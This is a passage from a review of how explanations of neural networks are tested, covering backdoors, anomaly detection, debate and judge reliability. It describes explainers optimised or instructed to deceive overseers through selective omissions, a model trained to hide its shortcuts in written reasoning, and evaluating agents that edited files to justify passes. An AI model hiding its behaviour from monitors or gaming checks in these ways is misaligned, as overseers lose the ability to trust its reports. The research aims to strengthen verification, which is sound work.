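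Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activations. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences farthest along any direction in a region are therefore likely to be neighbours and have something in common. Some patterns held throughout one dataset but did not carry over to others. In any one dataset, for about a quarter of the word and neuron pairs checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. This happened in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages for only 7.4 percent of pairs. The researchers advise testing every hypothesis on several datasets, which helps only if one of them resembles the text to which the hypothesis will later be applied.

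### Later cases

Explanations based on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can still fail on inputs unlike those tested. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 that track whether a question is answerable. Features that worked on one dataset transferred inconsistently to others. Probes trained on the model's activations did better than SAE features on data similar to their training data, but their results on new datasets also varied widely.

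*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that identifies English prompts mentioning a living room. Classifiers that relied on this feature did worse when the prompts were translated into French, and the researchers suspect that the feature is active only on the English phrase. If so, the explanation "mentions a living room" would pass any test that used only English text.

In experiments on images, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that a detector built from SAE features could correctly reject unfamiliar negatives (images without the concept) while becoming much worse at recognising the concept. Adding unfamiliar negatives to a test therefore doesn't remove the need for unfamiliar positives.

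Circuits also depend on the prompts used to find them. Chen and colleagues, who found two almost separate circuits for the same task, define a circuit's faithfulness over a distribution of prompts. They say that a circuit faithful on the distribution is also faithful, within the same tolerance, on any subset of it. That is true if the tolerance holds for every prompt. If it holds only on average, a circuit can match the model on 99 percent of prompts and fail on the rest, which might be the only prompts with a particular sentence structure.

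*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, includes transfer as one of its six checks. It scores a circuit on a related task without searching for a new circuit. Reports of the result have to include the original score, because a circuit whose faithfulness goes from 0.20 to 0.18 has kept 90 percent of a score that was already low. Such weak circuits are common with some methods. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* took circuits found on one version of a task and scored them on the other versions. With one fast search method, 17 of 59 circuits had a faithfulness below 0.3 even on the version they came from, and four did no better there than a fully ablated model.

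A label may also hold mainly for the text someone examined when proposing it. The "previous-token head" label, for example, fitted only 42 percent of ordinary passages. More varied test text would expose many of these failures, but it would be much less useful for finding a failure that somebody has hidden.

### Triggers that no efficient test can find

A backdoor makes a model behave differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can secretly train it so that a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval.

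Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, the component sets the answer; otherwise, the original classifier does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the modified classifier differs from the original. An explanation that mentions only income and debt would therefore pass every test that consists of running the classifier, however cleverly the verifier chose the inputs.

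Someone who read the weights might still notice the signature check. The second construction prevents this for two simple kinds of network that learn from random features. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered network from a clean one, even when given the weights, the data and those random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and it does not cover trained transformers.

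The second result also limits what explanations can show. Suppose that, for any clean network of this kind, an efficient explainer could write an explanation that an efficient, sound verifier would accept as showing there was no backdoor. Running the two together would then separate clean networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. A sound verifier must therefore reject nearly all the clean networks too, unless the explainer has information that the weights and training records don't reveal.

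The bank could avoid the problem by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding proof that the company ran the training correctly. This would work for a company that only rents out computers, but it is much harder to arrange when the company also designs the training.

An attacker who can only mislabel training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if training can teach a model the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both failed when it was cryptographically hard. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and the proof doesn't cover backdoors written directly into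 the weights.

### When defence is possible

A defender may do better by waiting for the trigger to arrive. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
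4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can learn new functions from small samples of the suspect function's outputs and take their majority vote on the input in question. A small sample will probably miss the altered inputs, so the new functions tend to give the unaltered answer, and a disagreement with the suspect function suggests a backdoor. The samples must still be large enough to learn from, so the defence works reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is well below $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible way. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game because a sample large enough to learn from is more likely to miss the altered inputs.

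A defender with realistic computing power can still win whenever there is an efficient way to learn functions of that type. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general logic circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can scramble a circuit to hide where it makes an exception.

Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about an input's bits, are much easier to defend. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of following a path with 30 or more questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a path about that long, so the defender can flag any input that takes one. This check uses the input's path through the tree and needs no other inputs.

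Christiano and colleagues hope for similar checks on neural networks, but they give an example where an obvious check, looking for parts in an unusual state, would miss a backdoor. A formula on 100 bits should output 1 only when the last two bits are both 1. A backdoored version gives the wrong answer on a single input out of $2^{100}$. Its parts are arranged so that each one receives every combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time on random data, so even the backdoor input puts no part in an unusual state.

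Researchers study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it detects signs that it is in training. Nobody picks the trigger at random here, so guarantees that assume a random trigger don't carry over directly. A defence based on learning is also less reassuring when learning produced the problem. But developers can also follow the model's training, as in the "train and explain" principle.

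### Searching for counterexamples

A verifier can search for inputs that contradict an explanation instead of drawing them at random. It could use gradients to change a prompt word by word, or ask another model to write difficult cases. Any counterexample it finds disproves the explanation, but if it finds none, a different search still might. Training a model to resist one kind of search generally gives it only weak protection against others.

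*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. To find this trigger, a tester would have to write news articles from 2032 that the model accepts as real, but the model may detect that the names and events don't fit together. Cryptography can make the search impossible in practice. If a model misbehaves only when a scrambled version of its input starts with a long string of zeros, nobody knows a way to find such an input much faster than guessing.

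Hilton suggests asking the verifier only to estimate the probability of misbehaviour, without necessarily finding an example. A tester who doesn't know who will be president in 2032 can randomise the name, along with every other detail they are unsure of. Almost all the resulting articles will be unconvincing, but a few may be convincing, and the verifier estimates the probability over all of them.

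### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether such estimates are possible. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as Python fragments ending in a colon. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs per model and text type to find the true probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

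Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution $q$ that favours the event and then corrects for having done so. If $p$ is the original distribution, $M(x)$ the model's top token and $t$ the target token, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

A hit on an input that $q$ makes 10,000 times more likely counts as one ten-thousandth of a hit. One method raised the probability of helpful tokens at each position separately. The other changed one token at a time in a guided random walk, so it could also find helpful combinations of tokens.

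A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, constructs artificial activations instead of looking for examples. It splits each of the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, which it assumes are independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real activations into more than four billion artificial ones, and counts how many of those would produce the token.

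Importance sampling did best, followed by the decomposition. A simple bell-curve fit was barely better than always guessing the same number. The guided walk overtook the simpler search on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like the decomposition because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, which is sometimes infeasible. For instance, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

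They scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would receive an infinite penalty, so each method's estimates were adjusted before scoring, using the known true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that an auditor wouldn't have those probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the decomposition tended to overestimate, most of all for those tokens.

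Parulekar and Liu propose reaching a rare event in stages. If one in ten of the remaining activations passes each of nine successive thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a billion, but no stage requires seeing anything rarer than one in ten. Their method was less biased than the decomposition, but its errors varied more between tokens. The ranking of the two methods depended on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Their method also draws activations from a fitted distribution, and some of its largest underestimates occurred where the tails of that distribution were wrong.

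In principle, the rare event could be a wrong prediction by an explanation, since these methods accept any property of the output that a program can check. So far they have handled only single tokens, in small models, on text whose tokens are independent of each other. Beating sampling on rare events in wide random networks was further progress, but it did not yet bring the methods closer to handling realistic text. The estimate also applies only to a chosen distribution. Broadening that distribution to include every possible deployment input helps only if the method remains accurate at the resulting tiny probabilities and the model can't trigger the event by accident.

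### Flagging answers with an unusual cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks each new input as it arrives, so the explanation doesn't have to hold everywhere. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show. People want to know whether the diamond will really be there, but the footage would look the same if someone had tampered with the cameras. The proposal is to explain why the model predicts a visible diamond on trusted examples, where nobody has touched the cameras. On a new input, the verifier checks whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, the system raises an alarm, so people don't have to anticipate each kind of tampering.

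Since nobody can yet produce such explanations for large models, experiments use simpler substitutes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one set (the Alice cases) and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained a name from another (the Bob cases). Anomaly detectors learned what normal processing looks like from easy Alice questions, then had to pick out the Bob cases among harder questions with new names. Most detectors measured how far the model's activations, or the estimated effects of ablating its parts, were from the normal range.

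The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic. On questions about city populations, the best one reached an AUC of 0.99 for Mistral but only 0.58 for Llama, which is not far above chance. On judging sentiment, the best results were 0.76 and 0.74. No detector worked across all models and tasks, and detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed in the same cases. Detectors also scored low for Llama on three other tasks, but Llama hadn't properly learned the shortcut in those tasks, so there was little to detect.

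These results are better evidence about statistical outlier detection than about the original proposal, because none of the detectors checked an explanation. An outlier detector also can't easily distinguish a harmless new topic from a dangerous new mechanism. Checking explanations might work better, but it has a similar problem. A model may give the same answer for several good reasons, and if the explanation covers only the usual one, the others will cause false alarms.

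### Covering every input

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. The compact proofs about models that find the largest of four numbers cover every possible input, so a change in the inputs seen in deployment cannot make the theorem false. But the certified accuracy is an average that counts every input equally. If a proof certifies 95 percent of inputs, the inputs in deployment could still all come from the other 5 percent. Developers could prevent this problem by having the model answer only when an input belongs to a certified group, provided that refusing the rest is acceptable.

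Suppose a network has a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave only on texts with a certain hash. A search for inputs that cause misbehaviour will find nothing, but a valid proof about every input has to account for the part of the network that checks the hash, so an attempt to prove the network safe would fail. The main difficulty is that such attempts also fail for most harmless networks of substantial size, so the failure wouldn't show that this one is unsafe.

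## Explainers that are optimised to pass

So far, false explanations have mostly passed tests because of bad luck, a weak judge or a narrow set of inputs. They pass far more often when researchers select for high scores, either by running an explainer many times and keeping the text that scores best or by training the explainer on the score. A capable explainer might also have a reason to mislead researchers. Testing on more inputs helps a lot when an explanation scored best by luck, but much less when the explainer was trained on the score or is trying to deceive.

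### Keeping the best of many

Another candidate explanation is easy to generate. Van der Ben and colleagues, for instance, got a separate description and set of scores each time they randomly drew ten example passages.

Suppose an explainer writes 16 descriptions of a feature, all mediocre, with a true balanced accuracy of 0.70. On a detection test with 50 positives and 50 negatives, the standard error of each score is

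$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac{0.7\times0.3}{50}+\tfrac{0.7\times0.3}{50}}\approx0.046$$

The largest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring description will score around 0.70 + 1.77 × 0.046, or 0.78. If the pass mark is 0.75, a single description has about a 16 percent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 16 passes is about 94 percent. On fresh passages, the highest-scoring description would average 0.70 again.

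If some descriptions really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of their true quality, $e$ that of the noise, and $\kappa_K$ the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. From a result by Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by an average of

$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

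With $s=e=0.046$ and 16 candidates, the winner scores about 0.115 above the average candidate, and half of that is luck.

Hu and Tang measured the effect on language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the loop reused 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it reused 256. After the first round, most rewrites made the model worse. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. An agent that repeatedly revises an explanation against the same passages also risks inflating its score.

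Testing on fresh passages doesn't remove every kind of luck. A winner may have scored well because of the judge's mistakes, and the same judge will repeat them on new text. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found a similar problem with decision policies in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. Splitting the data into separate samples doesn't prevent inflated estimates when a fitted model evaluates the policies.

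### Training on the score

Training a model against a judge exploits the judge's mistakes much more thoroughly than picking the highest-scoring output does, because each round of training makes outputs that benefit from those mistakes more common. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this in a model that learned to write critiques. When its score depended on how many points from human critiques it covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. The researchers then used a score that also penalised irrelevant points. After longer training, the model repeated identical critiques, so they told the judge to check for repetition.

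An explainer can be optimised to pass a test without any change to its weights. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites a case in which one model kept revising its output in response to another model's evaluations. The evaluator's scores could keep rising while the true quality of the output fell.

A trained model can also learn the format of a test. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's stored text snippets, most of which centre on the strongest activation. Its score fell by 63 percent on natural text. A copy trained without descriptions reached 83 percent of the original's score on held-out snippets, so most of that score didn't require the descriptions.

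One response is to take the training signal from the target model instead of a judge. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models. The explainer names a property that supposedly affects the reward, the system rewrites an answer to change that property, and the reward model scores the rewritten answer. An explanation can't pass just by sounding persuasive, but the rewriting step could still produce misleading results. For example, if a rewrite meant to remove confident phrases also shortens the answer, the explanation "rewards confidence" might pass when the reward model actually rewards length.

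Google reported a case in which training changed what a model wrote about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. According to the company's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This was a small run and not part of any released model. Nobody had tested the written reasoning against activations either, but an explainer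 trained on how its text looks to a judge would be under the same pressure.

### True accounts that leave things out

A deceptive explainer can choose errors that the test does not detect. In *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025) showed that language models instructed to cooperate as explainer and scorer could keep high scores while hiding content from an overseer.

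Even with an honest scorer, an explainer can mislead without writing anything false. In the earlier example, a feature is active on polite requests and, once in every 1,000 activating passages, on a phrase that switches on hidden behaviour. The description "active on polite requests" is true but leaves out the phrase. A test with 100 random positives has about a 10 percent chance of including it. If the phrase appears once, the description misses one positive in 100 and its balanced accuracy falls by 0.005, which is too little to make it fail under any reasonable pass mark.

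In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model answering science questions has to break its reasoning into small claims, and a verifier can challenge any of them. Checking each claim separately makes false steps easier to find, but it doesn't help with a selective account, because none of the steps in it are false.

The tests differ in how they treat whatever an explanation leaves out:

| Test | Effect of an omission |
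|---|---|
| Checking or flipping single claims | None |
| Output test with random distractors | None, if the description still beats the distractors |
| Detection and fuzzing | Lowers balanced accuracy by half the share of sampled positives that the description misses |
| Reconstruction test | Lowers the score if the missing content would have improved the rebuilt activation |
| Interchange intervention | Lowers the accuracy if the missing mechanism changes the output on a tested pair |
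| Causal scrubbing or circuit faithfulness | Usually lowers the score if the missing part matters on the test inputs |
| Planted answer | Counts against the explainer if the answer key includes the missing part |
| Heuristic argument | Can make the estimate wrong |
| Compact proof | Can weaken the guarantee but not make it false |

The tests that best catch omissions target the parts of the network that the explanation doesn't mention. Causal scrubbing randomises these parts, circuit tests ablate them, and compact proofs assume they behave as badly as possible. Only the proofs do this for every input their guarantee covers.

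An explainer can also omit a whole feature by declining to describe it. Van der Ben and colleagues told their explainer to say if a pattern was unclear, which is sensible because the alternative is to make something up. But if the final average covers only the features that received a description, skipping a feature doesn't lower the score. Counting skipped features as unexplained, and sending a random sample of them to a different explainer, would at least penalise these omissions.

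### Unrelated judges and unpredictable tests

Suppose a judge accepts 5 percent of false descriptions. An explainer that submits 100 false descriptions is almost certain to get at least one accepted. If a second judge has the same error rate and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, both will accept only 0.25 percent of false descriptions, and the explainer's chance of getting at least one accepted by both falls to 22 percent. But if the judges share four-fifths of their mistakes, both will accept 4 percent, and the chance is 98 percent.

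Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes, since language models learn from much of the same text. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving both judges descriptions known to be false, such as "the word 'stop'" for a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't". At least one judge should also take no part in training or selecting the explainer. An independent reconstructor exposed private codes because it had no part in either.

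Test inputs should be just as unfamiliar to the explainer. Interactive proofs show how much a verifier can gain from randomness. Suppose someone claims that $C$ is the product of two large matrices $A$ and $B$. The verifier can draw a random list $r$ of zeros and ones and check whether

$$A(Br)=Cr$$

which is much faster than multiplying the matrices. A wrong $C$ passes with a probability of at most 1/2, so it has less than one chance in 900,000 of passing 20 independent draws. But if the matrices have more than 20 columns, someone who knew the draws in advance could construct a wrong $C$ that passes all of them. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), which applies interactive proofs to language model agents, accordingly keeps the verifier's random seed from the prover.

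For explanations, this means the explainer should submit its text before anyone draws the test passages or swaps. If it revises the text after failing, the testers should make a new draw, and they should either limit the number of attempts or report it with the score. Otherwise, an explainer that keeps resubmitting could eventually pass by luck.

Random passages are still not enough if the format gives away the answer. Chen derives a limit for fuzzing. Let $\mathrm{TV}$ be the total variation distance between the marks in positive and negative items, meaning the largest difference in how likely any pattern of marks is in the two groups. A rule that looks only at the marks can achieve at most

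$$\mathrm{BA}\le\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV})$$

If the middle token is marked in 95 percent of positives and 5 percent of negatives, $\mathrm{TV}$ is at least 0.9, and a rule that ignores the description can score 0.95. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, every such rule scores 0.5 on average. Chen worked out how to make matched marks but didn't build a test set with them.

### What a Merlin-Arthur classifier guarantees

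Random tests often miss rare failures, so a verifier can also add an opponent that looks for them. Wäldchen and colleagues provide one of the few guarantees for such a setup, using the classifier from the boats and islands example. They call the helpful selector Merlin, the hostile selector Morgana and the classifier Arthur.

The guarantee concerns Merlin's average precision, $Q$. Take a random picture, let Merlin choose a piece of it, then take another random picture that contains the same piece. $Q$ is the probability that both pictures belong to the same class. If Arthur fails on at most a share $\epsilon_c$ of each class with Merlin's pieces, and Morgana makes him name the wrong class on at most a share $\epsilon_s$, then

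$$Q\ge1-\epsilon_c-\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1-\epsilon_c+\kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}$$

$B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. For pictures that contain pieces that convince Arthur, $\alpha$ measures how good Morgana is at finding those pieces relative to Merlin. $\kappa$, the asymmetric feature correlation, describes an awkward property that a dataset may have.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate $\kappa$ with pictures of fish and fruit. One class has six pictures with a single fish each and one picture with six fruits. The other has six pictures with a single fruit each and one picture with six fish. Each fish and fruit appears once in each class, so seeing one gives no information about the class. Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur will be right on 12 of the 14 pictures. Morgana can fool him only on the two pictures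 with six objects. Completeness and soundness are both 86 percent, even though $Q$ is only 0.5. With 100 kinds of fish and fruit instead of six, both would be 99 percent.

In the example with six of each, $\kappa$ is 6. The guarantee depends heavily on this number. With classes of equal size and error rates of 5 percent, it gives a precision of at least 0.90 if $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are both 1. Raising only $\kappa$ to 6 lowers this bound to 0.71. If Morgana is also only half as successful as Merlin, the bound falls to 0.56, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

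The error rates can be measured on a test set, but nobody can yet confirm that $\kappa$ is small for a realistic dataset. $\kappa$ can't exceed the number of pieces Merlin could choose from a picture, but that number is usually far too large to be a useful bound. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) offers some reassurance by showing that it is NP-hard to choose the least informative pieces that still achieve a given completeness and soundness. Under a further conjecture, even a good approximation is hard to find. But these results concern the hardest cases, and Wäldchen cautions that they don't rule out such deception. A particular dataset may be easy to exploit, and a selector doesn't need the best scheme to mislead people.

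In practice, the assumption about $\alpha$ requires an auditor's Morgana to be about as capable as the developer's Merlin, so the guarantee is weakest when the explainer is much stronger than anything the auditor can use.

Wäldchen and colleagues used census data to test whether this arrangement prevents concealment. They trained a classifier to accept only men, let Merlin reveal one fact about each person, and penalised him for revealing their sex. Without Morgana, Merlin showed "education" for men and "working hours" for women, and Arthur learned to infer the person's sex from which fact was shown. With Morgana in training and a moderate penalty, Merlin went back to revealing the person's sex. A higher penalty made him hide it, but accuracy then fell to 45 percent, so the classifier stopped discriminating too.

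The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the data because both correlate strongly with sex. When they kept these features, Merlin could use them to convey a person's sex. The guarantee ensures only that the chosen facts are informative about the class, so an auditor still has to notice that "husband" means a man.

*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the approach from pieces of the input to concepts, and again assumes that $\kappa$ stays bounded. In both versions, the classifier must be trained for the game, so the guarantee doesn't apply to explanations of an existing language model. The guarantee also covers only what the selected information reveals about the class, not how the network computes its answer.

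### Debate and prover-verifier games

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Wäldchen and colleagues give counterexamples showing why debate doesn't straightforwardly provide an information guarantee like the one for their own method.

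Running the target model can settle many disputes in a debate about a neural network, an advantage that most other debates lack. If one model defends the explanation "active on polite requests", its opponent can submit the strange phrase, and the verifier can run the target model on it. If the explanation claims a mechanism, the opponent can submit a swap whose result it expects the proposed algorithm to predict wrongly. In either case, the judge doesn't need to weigh rhetoric. Rewarding the opponent for each valid counterexample would also encourage it to look for omissions, which random sampling mostly misses.

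But the opponent still has to find the phrase. If the trigger is cryptographically hidden, no efficient opponent can find it, and the defender wins with a misleading description. An opponent that is a copy of the explainer may overlook the same things, or have the same reason not to report them. Losing a debate is therefore strong evidence against an explanation, but the value of a win as evidence depends on how capable and motivated the opponent was.

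Prover-verifier games train a prover and a verifier together. The prover learns to write convincing solutions, sometimes in a helpful role and sometimes in a sneaky role that argues for a wrong answer. The verifier learns to tell the helpful solutions from the sneaky ones. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applied this method to grade-school maths and found a trade-off between how well a model performs and how easily people can check its solutions.

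*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by leaving the solver unchanged and using a separate model to explain its solutions. A faithful translator writes a checkable argument for the solver's answer. A sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer, and is given the correct one so that it knows what to avoid. The paper proves that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator is true to the solver and the verifier is complete and sound.

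This division resembles the one between a target model and its explainer, but the verifier learns only to separate right answers from wrong ones. An argument can prove the right answer with reasoning the solver never used, which makes it a good proof but a false explanation of the solver. The theorem also describes an equilibrium that training may not reach.

Training a verifier this way requires problems with known answers. Researchers can check claims about when a feature is active by running the target model. For claims about mechanisms, the obvious source of answers is models in which researchers have planted known mechanisms, but a verifier trained on those may not recognise false accounts of natural mechanisms. The 2024 paper leaves training with few or no known answers to future work.

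## What must still be trusted

Suppose a verifier accepts the description "active on polite requests" for a feature. Nobody has to take the explainer's word for it any more, but the pass is good evidence only if several other things are true:

- The code carried out the test that people think it did.
- The judge model applied the description correctly and did not collude with the explainer.
- The test covered what the sentence claims.
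- The feature is something the target model uses, and not a by-product of how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) divided up the activations.
- The test inputs resembled those in deployment. A test on English web text is little help to a hospital that sends the model Portuguese notes.
- The deployed model computes the same thing as the tested one.

### Errors in the test code

Code can run without a single error message and still produce a misleading score. The forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* gives an example from a circuit of about 1,000 nodes that makes verbs agree with their subjects in Gemma 2 2B. Let $m$ be the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness on a prompt is

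$$F=\frac{m_{\text{circuit}}-m_{\text{ablated}}}{m_{\text{model}}-m_{\text{ablated}}}$$

where $m_{\text{ablated}}$ is the value when every node takes its average activation. If the full model is unsure of the answer, the denominator can be close to 0. With $m_{\text{circuit}}=1.4$, $m_{\text{ablated}}=0.4$ and $m_{\text{model}}=0.5$, for instance, the prompt scores 10. That is enough to give ten prompts a perfect average of 1 even if the other nine score 0.

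The circuit averaged 0.833 over all prompts, but only 0.526 over those where the model clearly preferred the right verb. It worked well on about half of those prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

Another post, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, identifies six ways ablation experiments often differ. In case studies of three published circuits, faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to such details. Two researchers could therefore both write correct code and still disagree about whether the same circuit passes.

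Standard benchmarks have similar problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the measures in SAEBench, partly by scoring the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds. Two measures did so badly at their standard settings that Chanin recommends dropping them, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

### Checking research by running it

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had AI agents check interpretability research by rerunning its code. Their system, MechEvalAgent, evaluated 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them, ten attempts to replicate published findings and ten investigations of open questions, and people had written the other ten.

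The evaluating agents answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions. They checked whether the conclusions followed from the results, whether the code ran and did what the plan described, and whether the findings held for a new model or new data. To test reproducibility, one agent repeated the experiments without seeing the original report, and another compared the results. A project passed a check only if it passed in all three evaluation runs.

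Three human experts filled in the same checklists, one expert per project, and agreed with the agents more than 80 percent of the time. The agents caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and reported another 51 that the experts had missed. Agreement fell to about 45 percent when the agents could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it.

In one replication, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for a circuit that completes acronyms. The agents got 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, an undisclosed limit. The expert had found nothing wrong. In a study of unanswerable questions, ablating the proposed circuit had 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation, which contradicted the claim that the circuit was important. The expert had noted only that the justification was insufficient. Elsewhere, code that should have checked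 whether examples were valid for the task checked only whether they were on a list.

The experts found 20 failures that the agents missed. For example, one report presented +0.13 as a neuron's support across a whole multilingual task, when the figure came from translation alone.

Some of the 51 extra failures are debatable. The agents counted repeated blocks of code as redundant where the experts didn't, and requiring three passes makes a failure more likely. But if all the reported failures were real and the two groups found them independently, the estimated total would be 87 × 118 / 67, or about 153. Together they found 138, so both would have missed about 15, or more if they tend to overlook the same things.

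The evaluating agents also needed supervision, because an agent that decides whether an explanation passes a test shouldn't be able to edit the test. In early runs, an agent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted file access and monitored for changes.

### How far to trust the judges

Researchers can check a judge model against people, provided the people agree with each other. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between judges and humans was 0.75 on the quality of descriptions and 0.86 on whether an agent had identified the circuit's task. But kappa among the humans was only 0.46 on whether an agent's planned experiment would test its hypothesis. A judge's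 verdict on that question is therefore hard to validate, even though a verifier needs to catch persuasive descriptions backed by irrelevant experiments.

Adding more judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested six language models as judges of whether AI agents had used software tools correctly. All six failed in similar ways on hard cases, which suggests they had picked up the same biases in training. This is only indirect evidence about judges of neural network explanations, which the experiment didn't test.

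### Turning a sentence into a test

The same label can be read as several claims. "Previous-token head" might mean that a head attends most to the previous token on every input, on most inputs, or only where a particular task requires it. For the head in Pythia-160M with this label, the first two readings are false and the third might be true. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that a label becomes ambiguous when a component shows a pattern only some of the time.

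In the MechEvalAgent study, agents and experts disagreed about whether some findings generalised to a new model. The agents sometimes accepted that a finding carried over because the new model's early layers had the same broad function. The experts thought this was too little evidence.

A language model that writes the test sentences for a description also has to interpret the description. If the model takes "polite requests" to mean sentences containing "please", the test will cover only that narrower claim. Stating the intended meaning in advance at least stops anyone from choosing a convenient one afterwards.

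### Whether the features are real

If a description fails its test, the description may be wrong, or the network may have been split into parts badly. A pass supports the description but does not show that the split was a good one. Sharkey and colleagues say that current methods for splitting networks lack solid theoretical foundations.

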